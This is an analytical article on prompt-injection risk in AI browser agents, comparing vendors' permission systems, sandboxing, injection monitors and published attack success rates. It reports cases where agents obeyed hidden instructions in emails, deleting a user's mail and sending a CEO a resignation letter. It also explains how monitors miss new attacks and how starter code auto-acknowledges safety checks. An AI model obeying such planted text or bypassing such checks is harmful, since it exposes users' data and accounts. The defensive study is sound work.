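Anthropic's help pages state that some actions need explicit permission in every mode, which conflicts with their description of "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask. Possibly the software stops asking in this mode, while the model still tends to ask before the most sensitive actions. The launch post supports this reading, since it mentions that Claude kept some safeguards for such actions even in its early autonomous mode. If so, the remaining protection depends on the same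 model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is also inconsistent. It lists "inputting sensitive data" as prohibited, but elsewhere describes a confirmation before Claude enters sensitive information. Users who rely on a particular rule would be wise to test it on something harmless first.

### Blocked sites and administrators' lists

Anthropic also blocks some categories of website altogether. At launch, these included financial services, adult content and pirated content. By November 2026, adult and pirated content remained blocked, but users could allow Claude to open financial sites. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. It also concedes that its lists probably miss some sites.

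On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can set an allowlist of sites where Claude may work and a blocklist of sites it may never use. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time. The lists don't restrict employees' own browsing. If someone types a blocked address into the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the page loads with a warning banner, and Claude's tools are disabled. In organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude can't open any site until an owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

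### OpenAI's per-site prompts

The Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in the user's signed-in Chrome profile and asks before using each new website. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Permission for one chat is a sensible middle option, because it covers the user's task and ends before an unrelated one begins. Users can turn off the prompts with a setting OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Access to browsing history has no always-allow option, so Codex asks each time.

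Chrome gives the extension permission to read and change data on every website. OpenAI's software sets the narrower limits, which protect the user only if the software enforces them correctly.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes finer controls for companies. Administrators write rules for each origin, the same unit that the same-origin policy uses. They can allow a site but block file uploads to it, which closes one route for leaking documents. They can also limit an approval to the agent's response to a single message, and stop employees from saving permanent approvals. An employee's approval never overrides an administrator's restriction.

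### Trusted sites that carry strangers' text

Site permissions would have helped against the attack on Comet. The user had asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, so a request for permission to open Gmail would have looked out of place. The check also doesn't rely on the model, because software can compare an address with a list. But a user who had already chosen to always allow Gmail would not have seen the request.

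Standing permissions also combine in ways that users may not expect. Each one covers a single site, but a leak between sites needs one site to read from and another to write to. With *n* allowed sites, the number of such routes is

*n × (n − 1)*

so ten allowed sites give an attacker 90 possible routes. Most would be useless in practice, because the attacker also needs to place text where the agent will read it and to collect the data where the agent writes it.

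Webmail meets all of these conditions on a single site. The user trusts it, anyone can send text to it, it holds private data, and it can send that data to any address. Before launching Claude for Chrome, Anthropic tested it with an email that posed as a message from an employer and asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted the user's emails without asking first. Anthropic says its later defences stopped this attack. A site permission could not have stopped it, because Claude never left the mailbox the user had asked it to process.

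Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a more damaging version. The user asks Claude to draft replies, and a hidden instruction in one email tells it to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. Under the current rules, Claude needs permission to delete emails permanently, but forwarding them isn't on the lists. Forwarding might count as entering sensitive information, although the agent types only an address and the mail service copies the message. The automatic safety check, which compares each action with the user's request, seems more likely to catch this than any site permission.

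Anthropic advises users to start with trusted sites and avoid those with "user-generated content from unknown sources". Taken literally, this advice would rule out email, social networks and any shop that shows customer reviews.

### Dedicated machines

Developers who build their own agents can put the whole agent on a separate machine. This is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system, or a container, a lighter form of isolation that shares the host's operating system. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers, recommends four precautions, and each leaves something exposed:

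| Precaution | What it helps prevent | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent in a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges | Attacks on the host computer, and accidents such as deleting its files | Anything the agent can reach over the internet |
| Keep sensitive data, such as account logins, away from the model | Theft of that data | Tasks that need an account |
| Restrict internet access to an allowlist of domains | Contact with malicious pages, and leaks to an attacker's own server | Strangers' text on allowed sites |
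| Have a person confirm consequential decisions, such as payments or accepting terms | Unwanted payments and agreements | Requests that the person approves without checking |

Anthropic recommended the same four precautions in September 2025. It also runs classifiers that scan screenshots for injections and steer the model to check whether an instruction came from the user, but it says the precautions remain important.

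The developer's program is a good place to enforce such limits. The model only proposes actions and the program carries them out, so the program can refuse a click or block an address whatever the model has read. Newer models make this harder because they propose several actions at once. Anthropic warns developers to check each action before it runs, since one batch can complete a multistep operation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts to operate the interface. A single script can perform many actions, so the limits have to apply to the functions the script can call.

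OpenAI's developer advice is close to Anthropic's. It recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine, an allowlist of sites and actions, and confirmation of anything hard to reverse. It also advises developers to treat on-screen text as untrusted and to count typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. OpenAI's setup guide states, "The model's request to act is not user permission." The guide's example container has no access to the host's files or credentials and can't reach external sites. For tasks that need the internet, the guide recommends network rules that allow only the necessary sites.

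The guide also sorts actions by how involved the user must be. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password or to get past a browser security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. For logging in to a site that the user asked to visit, permission in the original request can be enough. The same page recommends keeping a person involved in "authenticated flows", meaning work that requires a login, so a developer could reasonably adopt either rule. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the June 2026 guide, contained the same tension, but also told developers to decide in advance which sites, accounts and actions the agent may reach. Choosing the accounts in advance matters more than the login prompt, because it determines what the agent could reach if an injection succeeded.

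### Pending safety checks in OpenAI's API

When a developer's program runs OpenAI's model through the API, OpenAI can also attach warnings to the actions the model proposes. The program receives them as a list of "pending safety checks" with each action. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, one check has the code "malicious_instructions", which indicates a suspected injection. The program has to report the check as acknowledged in its next request, or the API returns an error and the task can't continue.

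OpenAI can't tell whether a person has read the warning or the program has acknowledged it automatically. The developer who started the thread asked how to avoid the error or have the agent ignore it and continue. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which hosts browsers for AI agents, provides starter code that acknowledges every check by default. Steel warns against using that setting in production and tells developers to show the checks to a person. OpenAI's own current sample is safer because it stops when a check is pending. Users of a finished product can't easily tell which approach its developer chose.

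### Accounts inside the isolated machine

A virtual machine protects the files, programs and logins outside it. If the user logs in to Gmail from inside, an injection can misuse Gmail just as it could on the user's own computer. The products therefore differ less in whether they isolate the agent than in which accounts they let it use:

| Product | Where the browser runs | Accounts the agent can use |
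|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Those already logged in |
| Codex extension for Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Those already logged in |
| ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser | The user's computer, with separate browser data | Those the user logs in to there |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | A remote computer | Those the user logs in to there, until the login expires |

The cloud browser has none of the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins. A new user who asks it to summarise a Reddit thread therefore faces little risk of the attack on Comet. Once the user has signed in to webmail for some other task, the cloud browser contains everything the attack needs.

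In Chrome, users can get a similar separation by creating a second profile with its own cookies. Anthropic recommends using a profile without access to banking, healthcare, government or other sensitive accounts. An email account created just for the agent would limit exposure further, because an attacker who gained access to it through an injection could read only the messages the user had chosen to put there.

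## The risk that vendors measure and acknowledge

Restricting an agent's accounts limits what an attacker can gain by misleading it. Vendors also measure how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks under stated conditions that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If the agent obeys hidden instructions on 5 of 100 test pages, the rate is 5%.

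Residual risk is the risk that remains with all of a product's safeguards on. It depends on the attack success rate, how often users encounter attacks, and how much harm a successful attack does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

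### What changes the rate

The same agent can have very different attack success rates depending on how the vendor tests it. A test of the model alone leaves out the filters and monitors around it, so it usually gives a higher rate than a test of the finished product. The rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) succeeded in 13%.

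Models can resist a fixed set of attacks more easily than an attacker who adapts to their responses. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

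Many tests also leave out the user. Anthropic ran all its 2025 launch tests of Claude for Chrome in autonomous mode, where the extension acts without waiting for approval. Users who refused suspicious requests would have stopped some of the attacks that Anthropic counted as successes, though the studies of supervising users suggest they would not have stopped many.

### OpenAI's figures

For Operator's release in January 2025, OpenAI collected 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Instructions in its prompt reduced that to 47%, and the final trained model was susceptible to 23%, about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

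Every attack in the set had worked at least once, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But OpenAI knew these attacks while it was improving the model, so a new attack might succeed more often. On the same test, OpenAI reported 20% for o3 Operator in May 2025. That is an improvement of about one scenario out of 31, too small to mean much.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI switched to new tests and reported the share of attacks that the model resisted:

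| Attack in the visual browser | Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Active theft, where the agent must first fetch the data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent therefore failed a third of the time on active data theft, the kind of attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet. It did worse than o3 Operator on both kinds of theft, although it had more tools and so more ways to do damage. These results cover only the model, without monitors, confirmations or watch mode, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases.

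The rates have since fallen sharply. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which reach the model through web pages, emails and other outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance for the newer model, meaning that 0.21% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI also used an automated attacker of this kind to train Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to attacks similar to those used in training.

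Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tried 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from allowing 15 attempts instead of one.

The Astra card also gives some evidence on the value of asking the user. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then added a policy on when to get approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate started lower and fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks didn't improve. As with confirmation recall, OpenAI tested the models' own judgement, not the behaviour of a misled agent.

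### The prompt injection monitor

A prompt injection monitor is a separate model that inspects the agent's input and pauses the agent when it detects a suspected injection. Operator's monitor examined the current screenshot and, if it looked suspicious, prompted the user to choose whether to proceed. In May 2025, OpenAI called this monitor the "primary layer of defense" against injections.

The monitor caught 99% of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, missing one borderline case that didn't succeed against Operator. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Such quick repairs are an advantage over retraining the agent, but the 79% is probably a better estimate of the monitor's recall on new attacks.

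The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. If screens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 50 screens is

*1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 0.15*

or about 15%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain kinds of page, so fewer tasks would have one, but some would have several.

Most alarms would also be false if real attacks were rare. Suppose one screen in 100,000 contains an injection. The monitor would then raise about 336 false alarms for every real attack, which would give users good reason to dismiss them. OpenAI reports that 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but that figure comes from a test set in which injections were far more common.

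OpenAI has since become more sceptical of filtering. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that systems that classify incoming content usually miss fully developed attacks, because such attacks resemble social engineering more than obvious commands. In 2025 tests against ChatGPT, one such attack, an email about restructuring materials, worked 50% of the time. Operator's monitor also classified incoming content, so the criticism seems to apply to it.

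OpenAI therefore added a check, called Safe Url, on what leaves the conversation. When the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's text.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has made its browser tests harder as its models improved, so the rates don't fall steadily:

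| Published | Test | Model or product | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude for Chrome at launch | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning | 31.5% | 0.5% |

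At launch, Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields or a tab's title. New mitigations cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

The November attacker combined techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective. The safeguards from launch reduced its success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

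That 1.4% success rate rose to 16.7% when Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, against a newer and stronger set of attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic had also changed its grading and turned on extended reasoning, but the stronger attacks seem the most likely cause of the increase.

In browser tests of Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and no safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. Safeguards reduced that to 3.9%, or five of 129. With reasoning off, no attack got past the safeguards. But the red-teamers had developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, so attacks developed directly against Opus 4.8 might succeed more often.

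On computer use, the safeguards helped much less. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 14 test cases against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning. Single attempts succeeded 7.14% of the time without safeguards and 5.11% with them. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 50.0% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The increase is a single test case, so it doesn't show that the safeguards did harm, but they clearly didn't stop a persistent attacker. VentureBeat also points out that the 0.5% browser rate applies to Anthropic's own products, since developers who use the model through the API don't get those safeguards.

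Newer models do better still. With safeguards on, no attack in Anthropic's current browser test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Attacks invented later could also succeed, as happened with Opus 4.5.

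In late November 2026, Anthropic's help page still told users that its configuration with Opus 4.8 reduced attack success to "less than 0.08%". The system card gives 0.5% for the same model, more than six times as high. The help page refers to a test combining known effective techniques, which sounds like the November 2025 attacker. Anthropic built the harder test because Opus 4.8 had brought the success rate on the earlier one close to zero. The 0.08% therefore probably describes the easier test, and users would be safer relying on the system card.

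### Why the two series are not comparable

Operator's 23% and Claude for Chrome's 23.6% measure different things. OpenAI tested a model that it had already trained to resist injections, on 31 scenarios that had fooled its predecessors. Anthropic tested its extension without the new mitigations, on a different set of attacks. The companies also use different scales. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison sets Anthropic's 31.5% beside OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Higher is better on OpenAI's scale, and its test used known attacks on connected apps.

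Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common measure. The Decoder reports an attack success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures suggest an advantage for Anthropic's models, but they can't be used to rank the companies' browser agents. The benchmark, as OpenAI describes it, mixes coding and tool use with computer use, and the companies may have had different safeguards on.

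### How small rates add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The table below is hypothetical. It borrows three of Anthropic's rates to show the arithmetic and doesn't predict what would happen to any product.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
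|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

If attempts were independent, a 31.5% success rate per attempt would mean that ten attempts succeed at least once in about 98% of environments, but Anthropic found 62.8% for Opus 4.8. Attacks apparently succeed repeatedly in some environments and keep failing in others, so an attacker who repeats one trick gains less than this calculation suggests, though one who learns from each failure may gain more.

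An attacker can also reach many people with a single page. If 100,000 agents read a page whose hidden instruction works 0.08% of the time, it misleads 80 of them on average. The attack could therefore be worth the effort even though each user faces a small risk.

### What the vendors concede

OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that prompt injections "remain an area of concern" and called robustness to attackers "still an open research problem". It was more definite that December, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

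The same post shows why by describing an automated attacker OpenAI had trained, which could try an injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against such attacks. In March 2026, it also recommended designing systems to limit the damage "even if some attacks succeed".

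Anthropic writes in its help page from November 2026, "The risk is not zero." It warns that new attacks may fall outside its tests and could lead to stolen data. It also tells users, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including messages sent, purchases, and data accessed or modified. This covers actions performed "on your behalf", but Anthropic doesn't say whether that includes actions caused by an attacker's text.

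OpenAI's December post advises users to limit logins, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but it does not assign responsibility. OpenAI told developers using Operator's model through the API that careful oversight "remains essential".

### Is a low rate good enough?

On the day Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, Simon Willison called its 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate". Willison praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Willison also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

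Vendors justify releasing the agents despite the risk by arguing that several imperfect layers of defence, together with fast fixes, make careful use reasonable. OpenAI argues that finding attacks before attackers do and training against them makes exploitation harder and reduces the real-world risk, even if the risk never reaches zero. Anthropic says its improved defences gave it the confidence to release Claude in Chrome to all paying users.

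Measured attack success rates have fallen enough since August 2025 to weaken the complaint about 11.2% considerably. But no success rate measured on a finite set of attacks could meet Willison's demand for complete reliability. The vendors treat prompt injection more as banks treat fraud, accepting some losses and trying to keep them small. That seems reasonable for comparing prices or filling in a form, where a mistake does little harm, but much less so when the agent has access to an inbox that can be used to reset the user's other passwords.

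The argument about careful use has also weakened since Willison wrote. The 11.2% figure was for autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend at the time, and by default users had to approve high-risk actions. Automatic approval is now the default in the Cowork side panel, so Anthropic's case depends more on its classifiers and less on users being careful.
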